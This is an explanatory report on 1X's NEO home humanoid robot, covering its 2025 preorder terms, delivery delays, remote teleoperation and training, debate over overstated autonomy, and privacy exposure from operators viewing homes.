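# The 1X NEO home robot: its consumer launch, remote operators and the privacy debate

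## What 1X put on sale in October 2025 and what has been delivered

NEO is a two-legged humanoid robot for private homes that is 5 ft 6 in tall and weighs 66 lb. 1X Technologies, a robotics company based in California, opened preorders for it on 28 October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month. The company said that if NEO could not do a chore on its own, a 1X employee could guide it remotely while looking through its cameras. People have argued ever since about how much housework NEO can do without a remote operator, and about the privacy implications of letting a stranger look around a home through its cameras.

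Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person elsewhere, called an operator, who sees through its cameras and directs its movements. A robot performs a task autonomously when its own software carries it out, with no person directing its movements. Whether NEO is autonomous has to be judged task by task, because the same robot can fetch a cup using its own software and then fold shirts under an operator's control.

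Bernt Børnich, now the chief executive, and three others founded 1X in Moss, Norway, in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. According to *1X* (Segal, 2025), a profile for the investment research site Contrary Research, the company worked until 2023 mainly on EVE, a wheeled humanoid for warehouses, hospitals and security firms. Operators could control EVE remotely while its software learned from what they did. In March 2023 the company took the name 1X, raised $23.5 million in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund, and turned from industrial customers to the home. It showed the prototype NEO Beta in August 2024 and a refined version, NEO Gamma, in February 2025, then put their successor, NEO, on sale that October.

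### The offer

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch announcement, offered customers two ways to get a NEO. "Early Access" cost $20,000 and included priority delivery in 2026. The subscription cost $499 a month and would ship at an unspecified later date; Sifted, a startup news site, described it on launch day as part of a wider rollout to come later. Deliveries would begin mainly in the United States, with other markets to follow from 2027. The only payment due at the time of ordering was a $200 deposit, which 1X's *NEO* order page marked "Fully Refundable".

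*For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) gives the minimum rental term as six months, so a renter pays at least $2,994. Rent adds up to $19,960 after 40 months and passes the $20,000 purchase price with the 41st payment, so buying is cheaper for a household that expects to keep the same robot for three and a half years or more. That is a long time to commit to the first version of a product, though, and a renter can return a disappointing robot after six months without having paid the full price.

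1X said NEO would be able to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day, and would gain abilities with each software update. In the launch announcement, Jang and colleagues listed folding laundry among the chores NEO tackles, but on the order page 1X used "Laundry" as its example of a job for Scheduled Expert Mode, in which an employee guides the robot remotely. Owners could also teleoperate NEO themselves, without a 1X employee, using a phone app and a virtual reality headset. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot before the launch had watched people operate it remotely, so buyers could have learned about this from press coverage on launch day.

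### What the deposit buys

The $200 deposit buys a place on a waitlist and is not an order for a robot, according to 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), which are dated the day of the launch. When a robot becomes available for a customer, 1X e-mails them an Order Invitation to buy or rent one. The company does not commit to when it will send the e-mail or promise to work through the list in order. A customer's position can change depending on where they live and whether they want to buy or rent.

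Customers can cancel and get the whole $200 deposit back until fourteen days after 1X sends the invitation to order. After that, 1X keeps the deposit, even if the customer never orders or the e-mail never arrived. "Fully Refundable" was accurate on launch day, but the order page did not show the time limit beside those words. 1X can cancel a preorder at any time without a reason, provided it returns the money.

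A buyer who accepts the invitation must pay the rest of the price, $19,800 at the advertised price, before 1X accepts the order. A renter pays an initial fee, which may cover a minimum number of months that 1X will state in the invitation. The Pre-Order Terms do not fix the six-month minimum, and 1X can change the final price at its sole discretion until it charges the customer's card.

1X also says in its terms that the published specifications and performance data are a "general illustration", and it does not warrant that any product will match them. Such clauses are common, but this one has some practical relevance because NEO's design has kept changing. At launch each hand had 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways its joints can move. The hand that 1X presented in July 2026 had 25. That change favours the customer, but the clause would also cover a downgrade.

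The Pre-Order Terms leave the warranty, shipping, delivery and cancellation of an actual order to the Order Invitation or to the Terms of Sale, a later contract that 1X will present at the time of purchase. Until then, 1X caps its liability at the amount of the deposit, as far as the law allows. The Pre-Order Terms require the customer to consent to 1X's privacy policy but have no clause on remote operators. People therefore joined the waitlist before they could read the full conditions for having the robot at home.

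Customers put down $200 and can get it back at any time before the invitation and for two weeks after. These terms are much easier to defend than taking $20,000 in advance for an unfinished robot, but they also mean that a preorder is not yet a sale.

### Ten thousand robots in five days

The best-known number about the launch comes from 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), posted on 30 April. The company said it had booked out its entire production capacity for the next year in five days, and put that capacity at 10,000 robots. Trade reports shortened this to say that the first year's production had sold out.

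If 10,000 people each paid a deposit, 1X held $2 million. Sales would have come to $200 million if they had all bought the robot at the advertised price, and rentals to just under $30 million if they had all rented it for only the six-month minimum. 1X has not said how many people chose each option, and the deposit was small enough that someone with no firm plan to spend $20,000 could reasonably have paid it to keep a place.

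Ten thousand deposits in five days is a lot for a kind of product that almost nobody had ever had at home, and speculators had little reason to join because the terms forbid resale of the robot or the preorder. The figure is therefore good evidence of interest, but weak evidence of how many people will pay in full. That will only become clear once 1X sends out Order Invitations and the fourteen days start to run. The deposits also don't show that NEO works well, because the people who paid had not used one.

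The production capacity that 1X booked out in October 2025 was still only planned. The company received the final permits for its factory in Hayward, California, in January 2026. When it announced full-scale production at the end of April, it said it was "ramping toward" 10,000 robots a year.

1X described the preorder largely as a way to learn who wanted a NEO, where they lived and how many of them there were, so that it could plan production and choose markets. That seems right, since a long waitlist is worth more to the company as proof of demand than as cash. Two million dollars would not go far in a company with more than 200 people in one factory, and investors are considering much larger sums. According to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*, the Japanese investment group was discussing a deal that would value 1X at about $6 billion.

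1X has also promised robots to businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that in December 2025 1X agreed with the private equity firm EQT to supply up to 10,000 NEOs to companies that EQT owns, between 2026 and 2030. The full 10,000, spread evenly, would be 2,000 a year, a fifth of the stated first-year capacity. If household orders did fill all of that capacity, 1X could supply EQT's companies in the first year only if it built more than 10,000 robots or some people on the waitlist dropped out.

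### Delivery

1X makes motors, batteries, hands and most other important parts at its 58,000-square-foot Hayward factory, which it says it set up in three months. With a second site in San Carlos due to open later in 2026, the company put its capacity at up to 10,000 robots a year and said it aimed to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027.

These statements describe what the factories could make. The 30 April post reports that Hayward had made 17,000 motors by then, but gives no count of finished robots. The launch specification adds up to 75 degrees of freedom across the hands, arms, legs, neck and spine. At one motor for each, 17,000 motors would be enough for about 225 robots. The true number could differ, since some joints may need more than one motor and a factory keeps spares. Still, the estimate suggests that the production line was in its first months and far from making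 10,000 robots a year.

The targets also warrant caution because by the spring of 2026 1X was roughly a year behind its earlier plan. A month before the launch, Segal reported a 1X roadmap of thousands of NEOs in 2025, tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands in 2027. By the following spring, the company was speaking of at most 10,000 a year for the time being.

In the same post, 1X wrote that the question it heard most often was "Where is my NEO?" and answered that some customers would get theirs in 2026 and others later. Later deliveries were unavoidable, because even if Hayward had run at the full 10,000-a-year rate from the day of the announcement, it would have built only about 6,700 robots by the end of December. 1X was also giving its own staff priority for the first robots, to speed up development and testing in homes. Oitzman (2026), in *1X begins production of NEO humanoids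 in California facility*, reported in May that the line was supplying the company's research and its internal home-testing programme, and that shipments to the public had not begun but were due to start that year.

There is a decent case for putting NEO in the homes of people who helped build it before it goes to anyone else. It is a 66-pound machine that walks around near children and hot pans, and an early recall would hurt customers more than a late delivery. But 1X's delivery promise has also become easier to keep. At launch, $20,000 bought "priority delivery in 2026". By April, 1X said it was keeping its commitment to ship the *first* NEOs in 2026, which it could do by shipping a few dozen robots in late December while most Early Access customers kept waiting.

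Reports appear to conflict on whether any customer has received a NEO. Some headlines describe it as already shipping to US homes, and Segal's profile credits 1X with "initial consumer deployments". That profile is dated September 2025, before preorders opened, and the phrase probably refers to the 1X staff and early test users it describes as getting the earlier NEO Beta. The news reports of spring 2026 described customer deliveries as still to come. For instance, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the first private customers would have their robots by the end of the year.

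The most recent account is *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026), published on 3 November 2026. Koetsier still calls NEO "upcoming" and notes that the chief executive has promised robots in homes in 2026. The article is about a video from Dar Sleeper, 1X's chief designer, in which a NEO head without a body, a factory reject, puts on *The Lord of the Rings* when someone asks it to pick a film. Koetsier adds that other employees were using such heads to run the devices in their homes.

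As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any paying customer has received a NEO. 1X may have made a first delivery in November without announcing it, but that seems unlikely, since its chief designer has even made a video about a defective head. The company has until 31 December to deliver as promised. So far, everything known about NEO in a home comes from 1X, its employees and testers, and the few journalists it has given access to the robot.

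## How Expert Mode works and why 1X wanted it in customers' homes

1X wants each Expert Mode session to finish a chore for the customer and to produce a recording that helps NEO do that chore alone in future. Finishing the chore is the stronger reason for having a remote operator control the robot in someone's home.

### One load of laundry

An owner who wants NEO to fold a basket of clean clothes adds the job to a chore list in the app and picks a time. If NEO can't fold laundry yet, the owner also books an employee, whom Jang and colleagues call a "1X Expert", to guide it.

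At the agreed time, an operator wearing a virtual reality headset connects to NEO and moves its body with hand controllers. 1X's website described its Experts as "1X employees physically present in the USA", according to Gizmodo. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes the operator in The Wall Street Journal's launch-day video, who was "in a different room in the building". An operator working in a customer's home would be much further away, and a slow internet connection would make the job harder.

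Operating NEO remotely is hard. The operator wears a Meta Quest 3, a consumer headset, according to AI Productivity's *MIT Investigation*, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A headset and two controllers track little more than a person's head and hands, while NEO has 75 degrees of freedom, so software has to work out what most of the joints do. The operator also can't feel whether an object is soft or fragile, which Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* blames for some of the robot's clumsiness. In the Journal's test, which Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes, NEO took two minutes to fold one shirt.

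1X also keeps a recording of the session for future learning, Sandoval (2026) writes in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*. In its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X confirms that it uses data from "real world tasks" to build NEO's basic intelligence, although owners can opt out.

1X has documented the booking, the US-based employee and the use of the data, but most details of how an operator drives the robot come from reporters, whose accounts differ in emphasis from the company's. 1X's order page said an Expert would "remotely supervise" NEO's actions, which suggests someone who watches the robot work and occasionally steps in. The Journal's reporter saw a person moving the robot throughout. For a chore that NEO cannot do by itself, the reporter's account probably better describes what the operator does.

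Accounts also differ on whether buyers have to accept operators. The Israeli news site ynet reported that everyone who bought NEO in the first rollout would have to agree to let employees see through the robot and control it. The Jerusalem Post reported this requirement only for people who wanted to teach the robot complex tasks. The Jerusalem Post's version fits 1X's description better, since the owner has to book the session. An anonymous product listing, Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, likewise states that customers decide when an employee can look around.

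### How an operator's movements train the robot

Demonstration data are recordings of what the robot sensed and how it moved while a person controlled it. Each moment in a recording pairs NEO's camera images and joint positions with the movement the operator made next.

In imitation learning, engineers give a model the first half of each pair and have it predict the second. They measure the difference between the prediction and what the operator did, adjust the model to reduce it, and repeat over a very large number of pairs. Once the model is good enough, it can run without an operator. It predicts a movement, NEO makes it, the cameras capture the new scene, and the model predicts again.

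Redwood was the model that did this job in NEO at launch. 1X calls it a vision language model, meaning it works with images and words, so it can connect an instruction such as "get the door" to what the cameras see. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a model that also takes in sound and signals from touch sensors in the joints, and says a control system turns the model's decisions into joint movements 100 times a second.

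Such a system can learn some skills without operators. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the rival Californian company Figure, describes a comparable model that connects cameras, touch sensors and joint positions directly to the robot's motors. Figure trained the part that controls the whole body on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and on practice in simulation. Handling household objects is harder to learn this way than balance and walking, which are much the same in every house.

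Small errors can accumulate when a robot learns by imitation. Suppose that folding a shirt takes 200 steps and that the model picks a wrong movement once in a thousand. If NEO recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average 0.2 bad steps per shirt. But a mistake can leave the robot holding a half-dropped sleeve, a situation that no operator ever recorded. If it can't recover, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the average rises to about 19. For a chore of *T* steps with a small error rate *ε*, the expected number of bad steps is *εT* when the robot recovers and roughly *εT*²/2 when it doesn't, so without recovery, doubling the length of a chore roughly quadruples the number of bad steps.

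An unfamiliar room makes this worse because it raises the error rate from the first step. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robot software company Physical Intelligence, treats unfamiliar rooms as the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places and even a simple task has to work in all of them. A model that has only folded shirts on one white table may make mistakes on a dark bedspread.

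Recordings from many homes help because they familiarize the model with more rooms. They can also show it how to recover from mistakes. Operators drop sleeves too, and when they pick them up again, the model gets an example of what to do next, so a slightly clumsy session may be more useful for this purpose than a perfect one.

### Børnich's case

Børnich told the Journal that NEO's neural network still had to learn from real-world experience, and that early buyers were accepting a "social contract". He explained, as quoted by Gizmodo, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, he presented the first shipments as a kind of experiment in which customers would collectively help the robots learn.

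1X had a reasonable case for training NEO in customers' homes. Even a hundred test kitchens could miss a sticky drawer, an unusual washing machine or a dog bed in the hallway. Owners would also help select the training tasks, because they would book an operator only for chores that they wanted done and NEO couldn't do by itself. A laboratory has to guess which chores those are. Segal describes this as a deliberate strategy of training NEO on data from robots already in use in varied homes.

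Few people want a home robot that can't do much, but the robot needs time in homes to improve. New products often face this problem, and operators also help 1X get around it. An operator can use the robot to fold laundry in the first month, which gives the customer some reason to keep it while its software improves. 1X was open about its use of operators.

The Pre-Order Terms don't mention operators, though, so "contract" overstates the arrangement. Letting owners opt out of training makes the exchange fairer, but it also fits poorly with Børnich's argument. If 1X really can't improve NEO without customers' data, the company is relying on most owners not to opt out.

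### Whether the data have to come from buyers

The delivery delays have accidentally tested part of Børnich's claim. No paying customer is known to have received a NEO, so 1X has presumably had no Expert Mode recordings from customers' homes. It has still been developing the robot, and in January 2026 it announced the 1X World Model, a video-based AI model. ChoZan, a consultancy, reports that 1X had earlier trained Redwood on data from offices and employees' homes. Those homes have real clutter and laundry, and employees know much better than customers would what the cameras record. But Segal's profile lists only 663 employees, and many of them probably live in the same few areas.

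Figure has tried to collect varied data without putting a robot in the home. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. In four months, people in 108 countries uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million, a little under a dollar a video. Figure puts the rate at 30 minutes of new video every second, which is 43,200 hours a day. If 1X had 10,000 NEOs in homes and operators ran each one for an hour a day, it would collect 10,000 hours a day.

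An hour of NEO data is more useful than an hour of human video, however, because a video of someone folding a towel does not include the joint positions or motor commands a robot would need to do the same. Physical Intelligence found that its models could connect human video to robot movements much better after training on large and varied robot data, which suggests that human video works best as a supplement. Figure is more optimistic. It reports in *Project Go-Big* that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone, though navigating a room is much easier than folding a blanket. It also announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property owner with over 100,000 residential units, to gather more data.

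The best evidence on chores came in September 2026, when Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new model, Helix 2.5. The robot had to tidy toys, make a bed and fold towels in homes where Figure had collected no data. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, the robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety. A version that wasn't trained on the human videos succeeded 9% of the time. An otherwise identical version with that training succeeded 56% of the time, or in 237 of 420 trials according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

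That large improvement is evidence against the claim that a robot can only learn about homes from its owners. Figure did need data specific to the three chores, but it gathered that data elsewhere. Børnich had no such result in October 2025, so his view was more reasonable then than it would be now.

Operators may still be needed. A robot that fails 44% of the time at three chores its makers prepared it for would leave many chores unfinished, and someone has to finish them. The owner could do it, but after paying $20,000 may prefer that 1X did. Expert Mode is therefore easier to justify as a service than as a way to collect data, and 1X could offer the service without keeping the recordings.

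Figure's method also involves strangers. Its app lets people book a paid contributor to help with chores at their home or business. The customer can at least see the visitor and where the camera is pointing.

### The remote domestic worker

If an operator folds the laundry through NEO, the buyer is paying partly for a machine and partly for domestic labour. *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android*, a November 2025 blog post, asks whether this just makes NEO an expensive way of hiring help. At two minutes a shirt, NEO compares poorly with an ordinary cleaner.

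In a harsher objection on a personal blog, Pistolas argues that NEO makes domestic workers "Interchangeable, dismissible, and inhuman". A householder who employs a cleaner has to look that person in the eye, but NEO's owner never sees the worker's face, and a different worker can take over without the household noticing. Road to VR notes that the arrangement appeals to buyers because they have no employment contract or sick days to worry about.

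1X still has those obligations, because it is the employer. A US employee with a regular wage may well be better off than a cleaner paid in cash by several households, and doesn't have to breathe in oven cleaner. Pistolas also acknowledges that 1X is open about its workers, unlike companies that have passed off remote labour as AI. But good employment terms would not resolve the complaint about anonymity, because customers could know that a person was folding their clothes and still find it easy to treat that person as part of the appliance.

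The only description of how the operators are vetted is in the Robots in Life listing, which mentions background checks and confidentiality agreements. The listing is weak evidence because it lists a different computer chip for NEO than 1X's specification does.

If 10,000 robots each used an operator for an hour a day, 1X would need roughly 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts every day, almost twice the workforce that Segal lists. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, one household's sessions would cost about $600 a month, more than the $499 rent. 1X can afford generous use of Expert Mode for a small number of early customers, but with many more it would have to ration the sessions, charge more or make NEO need them much less often.

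This gives some weight to the suggestion in Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries* that worries about remote work may fade, since 1X has announced a software update that it says will reduce human involvement. The company has a strong financial incentive to reduce it. Doing so would address buyers' worries better than those of operators, whose recordings help train their replacement. Fortune (2025) raises the same concern about housekeepers, who may have to compete with the robot for work.

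## Whether 1X overstated what NEO could do alone

1X told buyers about its remote operators and listed only a few things that NEO would do alone from the first day. But its headline claims suggested that NEO could do most housework by itself, which the company had not publicly shown by December 2026.

### What 1X claimed

In the launch announcement, Jang and colleagues called NEO the world's first "consumer-ready" humanoid robot and wrote that it "Operates Autonomously", but the abilities they listed for its first day were opening doors, fetching things and turning off lights. On the order page, 1X wrote that NEO "works autonomously by default", was "built for full autonomy" and would arrive with "basic autonomy".

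Taken literally, these phrases don't contradict each other. "Built for full autonomy" describes an aim, and "basic autonomy" describes the robot a customer would get. "By default" means only that NEO uses its own software unless the owner books an operator, so a buyer can't tell from the phrase how much of the housework NEO can do on its own.

Many readers probably took it to mean that NEO did most chores alone and needed help now and then, and 1X encouraged that reading. Jang and colleagues told owners they could leave NEO a list of chores and "come back to a cleaner space every day". Opening doors and turning off lights wouldn't achieve that. On the order page, 1X also showed the word "Autonomous" with two examples, "Walk to Person" and "Put Away Dishes". Putting away dishes is real housework, but 1X didn't say there how many dishes NEO could put away or how often it dropped one.

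The claim that NEO was "consumer-ready" has held up worst. 1X was still redesigning the robot's hands more than eight months later, and there is no sign yet of a customer delivery.

### The Wall Street Journal's trial

The best outside evidence from the launch is *I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Was Wild*, a nine-minute film the newspaper published on 28 October 2025. In it, technology columnist Joanna Stern gave NEO several household tasks while an operator controlled it. NEO took a minute and seven seconds to bring a bottle of water from a nearby fridge, and two minutes to fold a shirt. It also vacuumed, and it loaded a dishwasher but nearly fell over while closing the door. It twisted its arm attempting the Macarena. Merritt and Road to VR both report that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously.

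Because a person was in control, the times measure NEO's body and its remote controls, not what its software could do. DroneXL (2025) reported that every advertised task required an operator, which is more than this evidence shows. Still, 1X had good reason to let NEO do something alone in front of a national newspaper if it could do so dependably. Fetching things was on the list of first-day abilities, yet an operator controlled NEO when it fetched the water. 1X had until delivery to get NEO to do everything on the list, but the trial suggests that in October 2025 the company didn't trust NEO to do even the simple tasks alone.

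If NEO learns to fold clothes by copying operators who take two minutes per shirt, it is unlikely to become much faster than they are without better hands or another way of learning.

The Wall Street Journal also released a longer interview with Børnich, noting in its introduction that many people had wondered what NEO could do on its own. About five minutes of the interview are about whether NEO can unload a dishwasher by itself, which 1X should have made clear on the order page.

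### The case against 1X

Critics argue that 1X was selling an ability NEO didn't have yet. Daring Fireball quotes the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee complaining that companies had lost the art of "waiting for a tech product to be actually finished" before unveiling it. In *first humanoid home robot*, a message to an AI education mailing list, Touretzky (2025) described what Brownlee was criticizing as a "fake it 'til you make it" strategy that often ends in disappointment.

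This objection is serious because customers carry the risk. A customer who buys NEO outright pays $20,000 whether or not the software improves, and 1X doesn't warrant the published performance. According to Geeky Gadgets, which summarises Brownlee's video, 1X's marketing also presented NEO as a tool for people with mobility problems. If the robot can't load a washing machine, someone who can't bend down to do it loses more than an enthusiast does.

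The launch footage made it hard to judge what NEO could do alone, because viewers couldn't tell from the robot's movements whether software or a person was choosing them. In an almost ten-minute video, 1X showed NEO organising books, opening doors and cleaning. BGR's *The 1X Neo Humanoid Robot Is Up For Order* (2025) reported that operators guided most of the demonstrations. It advised readers not to buy yet because the first customers would be beta testers.

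In *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android*, Steven Novella adds a third possibility, that a robot can repeat a sequence engineers programmed in advance. This works well in a factory but fails at home as soon as someone moves a cup. Novella expected NEO to need operators for nearly every real chore, and wondered who would make an appointment to have a dishwasher emptied. He also doubted that 1X could quickly make NEO reliable enough to work without them because, as with self-driving cars, the last few percentage points of reliability may take much longer than the first ninety.

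Crowe, in the trade publication The Robot Report, admired NEO's design but saw a "major gap" between what it could do and the autonomous robot that 1X was promising for 2026. He proposed that 1X market NEO as a platform for remote work, with the operator as the brains and the robot as the body. Although a "remote maid" is harder to sell than a robot, this description would have matched what Stern saw.

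### 1X's reply

1X has a good answer to the harshest version of this criticism, Daring Fireball's charge that NEO was "nothing but a scam". A scam hides what buyers would object to, but 1X described Expert Mode on the order page, directly after the words "autonomously by default", and let a reporter film the operator in a headset. Even DroneXL, which was scathing about the robot, called Børnich "refreshingly candid". Gulf News' *Meet NEO* cites a Fast Company preview in which 1X conceded that NEO would not handle every household task alone at first.

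1X told buyers that NEO sometimes needs a remote operator, but it didn't say on the order page how often. A buyer couldn't tell whether to expect an operator once a month or for every load of washing. The omission did limited harm in October 2025, when 1X was asking for only a refundable $200, but it will matter more when the company asks for the remaining $19,800.

### The 1X World Model

1X's defence also depended on a forecast that NEO would improve quickly. The company published its most detailed evidence for this on 12 January 2026 in *From Video to Action*, a technical post explaining its new World Model (1X, 2026).

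The World Model first generates a video of NEO doing the task, whereas most robot models predict movements directly from camera images. If someone asks NEO to pull a tissue from a box, the system takes that request and a picture from the robot's camera, and generates five seconds of video in which NEO's hand pulls out the tissue. A second model, called an inverse dynamics model, compares frames from the video and works out what movements would take NEO from one to the next. NEO then makes those movements.

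This method is attractive because the internet is full of video of people handling objects. 1X started with a video model of 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had already learned from web video how people and things tend to move. 1X trained it on 900 hours of first-person human video, then on 70 hours of NEO data so that the model would generate the robot's body instead of a human's. Almost all of the NEO data showed the robot picking things up or putting them down. The inverse dynamics model learned from 400 hours of robot data, some of it random movement.

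1X said the usual method needs tens of thousands of hours of robot data. The company now hoped that NEO would learn from its own attempts "rather than being limited by expert demonstrations". Less than three months earlier, Børnich had defended the use of remote operators in customers' homes partly as a source of training data.

1X tested the World Model on eight tasks and ran each one 30 times. NEO had some success at six of them:

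- grabbing chips
- opening a sliding door
- steaming a shirt
- ironing a shirt
- using a watering can
- scrubbing a dish

NEO failed all 30 times at pouring cereal and all 30 times at drawing a smiley face. Thirty failures in a row make a true success rate above about 10% unlikely, though they don't prove that a task is impossible.

Of the six tasks, only grabbing chips resembled those in NEO's own training data, so any success at ironing is impressive as research. Scrubbing a dish was the hardest, and versions of the model that lacked part of the training never managed it. 1X ran the trials itself, on one robot in the same setting, and acknowledged that the evaluation was not blind.

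In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from the box 30% of the time. When the system generated eight videos and NEO acted on the best one, the rate rose to 45%. If each video had an independent 30% chance of success and the choice had been perfect, the rate would have been about 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). The gain was smaller perhaps because the model tends to repeat its errors when it starts from the same image, or because NEO can miss a grasp even when the video looks convincing. 1X reports that the second problem does occur, because the model estimates depth poorly and NEO's hand may stop short of an object or overshoot it. The company also left automating the choice to future work, which suggests that a person picked the best video.

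The system was slow, too. It needed 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video and another second to extract the movements. A two-minute job like Stern's shirt would take 24 such clips, so if NEO had to wait for each one, the job would take nearly seven minutes, and the robot would stand still for nearly five of them. 1X had also not yet added the replanning that NEO would need to recover from mistakes in a longer chore.

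In a press release on the same day, 1X (2026) said the model could "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". This is true only if failed attempts count as actions. On the evidence of 30 trials, a customer who asked for a bowl of cereal would not get one, though the robot would move autonomously. The release also advertised "Robust Performance in Dynamic and Unpredictable Environments", but 1X listed faster reactions as a future goal in its technical post. The marketing overstated results that the engineers described fairly. This is a clearer case of exaggeration than anything on the October order page, because 1X already had the failure rates.

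By the end of April, 1X was describing NEO as "already better than marketed" and cited the World Model as a reason. That could be right if the comparison is with a promise to open doors and turn off lights, but the published results fall far short of a promise of a cleaner home every day.

### The new hands

In July 2026, 1X presented new hands that it said could "perform virtually any task a human can do with their hands", according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. The company's examples were building with LEGO, screwing in light bulbs, zipping a jacket and picking coins out of a wallet. It planned to fit the hands to the first robots it delivered.

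The three extra degrees of freedom matter less than they seem to, because they are in the wrist. The sense of touch is a bigger improvement. Sensors in the skin register pressure and sideways movement, so NEO can detect that a glass is slipping and tighten its grip before the glass falls.

Better hands increase what NEO can physically do, but software or a person still has to control them. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, relays WIRED's report that engineers had programmed some of the demonstrated movements in advance or controlled them remotely. Koetsier, in *Neo's amazing new hands*, reports that Sleeper, the chief designer, acknowledged that NEO would ship with more hardware capability than its AI could use. That is a sensible way to build a robot that will receive software updates, but customers would again be paying for abilities that 1X hoped to add later.

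The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) found NEO's hands its most convincing part and asked 1X to show the robot completing one ordinary chore entirely on its own. No independent trial of this appears to have followed. On 25 October 2026, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a VR headset. Such reports may partly repeat 2025 coverage, so they are weak evidence that NEO has made no progress, but 1X has given reporters little reason to describe it differently.

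### Why one good video isn't enough

Even the video that The Next Web asked for would prove only that NEO had succeeded once. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and a company naturally publishes the success. Edited video is even weaker evidence. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the roboticist Ludovic Righetti discusses a Tesla video made up mostly of shots two or three seconds long. He says that scientific papers require uncut footage, and that the lack of a single shot of a whole task usually suggests the robot doesn't do it well.

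A humanoid body can also lead viewers to overestimate what a robot can do. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dance by a humanoid is more misleading than the same movement by a robot arm. People know that a person who can dance can also carry a plate, and they assume the same of the robot.

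Chores also involve many steps, so small error rates add up. If NEO handles each item in a dishwasher correctly 95% of the time, it will empty a load of 20 items without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per item it would manage 82% of loads, and to reach 95% of loads it would need to get about 99.7% of items right. Novella's last few percentage points therefore matter a lot, since an owner who has to check for a broken glass after every third load hasn't saved much work.

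The missing figure is the share of chores that NEO finishes in ordinary homes without human help. It should cover every chore that owners ask for, including those that go to an operator. If 1X counted only the chores that NEO already knows, a robot that could only open the door might score 100%. The company should also report each chore separately, because the overall rate could be high if NEO worked hundreds of light switches but failed at a few loads of laundry.

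1X could probably produce a first version of this number now. It has been testing NEO in employees' homes. In a post about an earlier World Model, it also described predicting the success rates of different versions of its software and checking some of those predictions on real robots. Figure published its 56%, and buyers would learn more from a similarly unflattering number from 1X than from another video.

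## What remote operation exposes in the home and how far 1X's safeguards reach

As long as NEO needs help with chores, a 1X employee will sometimes look around the customer's home through its cameras. 1X's safeguards give owners decent control over when that happens and which rooms the employee can enter. They do much less about the recordings, which the privacy policy that customers had to accept doesn't cover.

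### What NEO can capture

According to 1X's specifications, NEO has two 8.85-megapixel wide-angle cameras and four microphones that can together focus on sound from one direction. The robot connects by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G, so switching off the router may not take it offline.

NEO can walk into the bedroom and open the wardrobe, while a security camera in the hallway records only the hallway. In *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*, Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015) compare remotely driven robots with video calls. People on a call can leave the laptop outside the bathroom, but the person driving a robot decides where its camera goes.

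A robot like this can expose a household in four ways:

- An operator watches and listens live.
- 1X keeps recordings and trains its software on them.
- Outsiders, such as hackers or the police, obtain the recordings or control of the robot.
- The owner uses NEO to watch other people at home.

### The operator's view

An operator can't take control without the owner's approval, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the software works as described, this is the strongest protection against unwanted viewing, because an owner can keep operators out of the home by refusing every session. But Børnich acknowledged that operators would do most of the robot's work at first, so an owner who always refused would have a robot that did very little.

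The owner also approves sessions on behalf of everyone else in the home, including visitors who may not know that an employee is watching. The lights on NEO's head, which 1X calls ear rings, could alert them. They change colour while an operator is active, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025), which cites PC Magazine. But visitors would have to know what the colour means, and 1X also uses the lights to show other information, such as the battery level.

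No-go zones keep operators out of the rooms an owner marks in the app. They should work well for a bedroom or a home office, but wide-angle cameras can capture part of a room through an open door, and microphones can pick up a conversation in the next room. 1X doesn't appear to have said whether a zone also blacks out the operator's view of the room or only stops NEO from walking in.

1X can also blur people in the operator's video. Hubers and colleagues tested how well blurring hides things by showing 140 people three short clips that a robot had filmed in an office. The researchers had left certain objects visible, blurred them, blacked them out or disguised them in other ways. Blurring worked well on book titles, and viewers identified only about 6% of the ones they weren't supposed to read. It worked less well on a hallway seen through a door, where some viewers could still tell what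 was there, while nobody could when the researchers blacked it out. Blurring laptops and screens made no statistically significant difference to how many of them viewers found.

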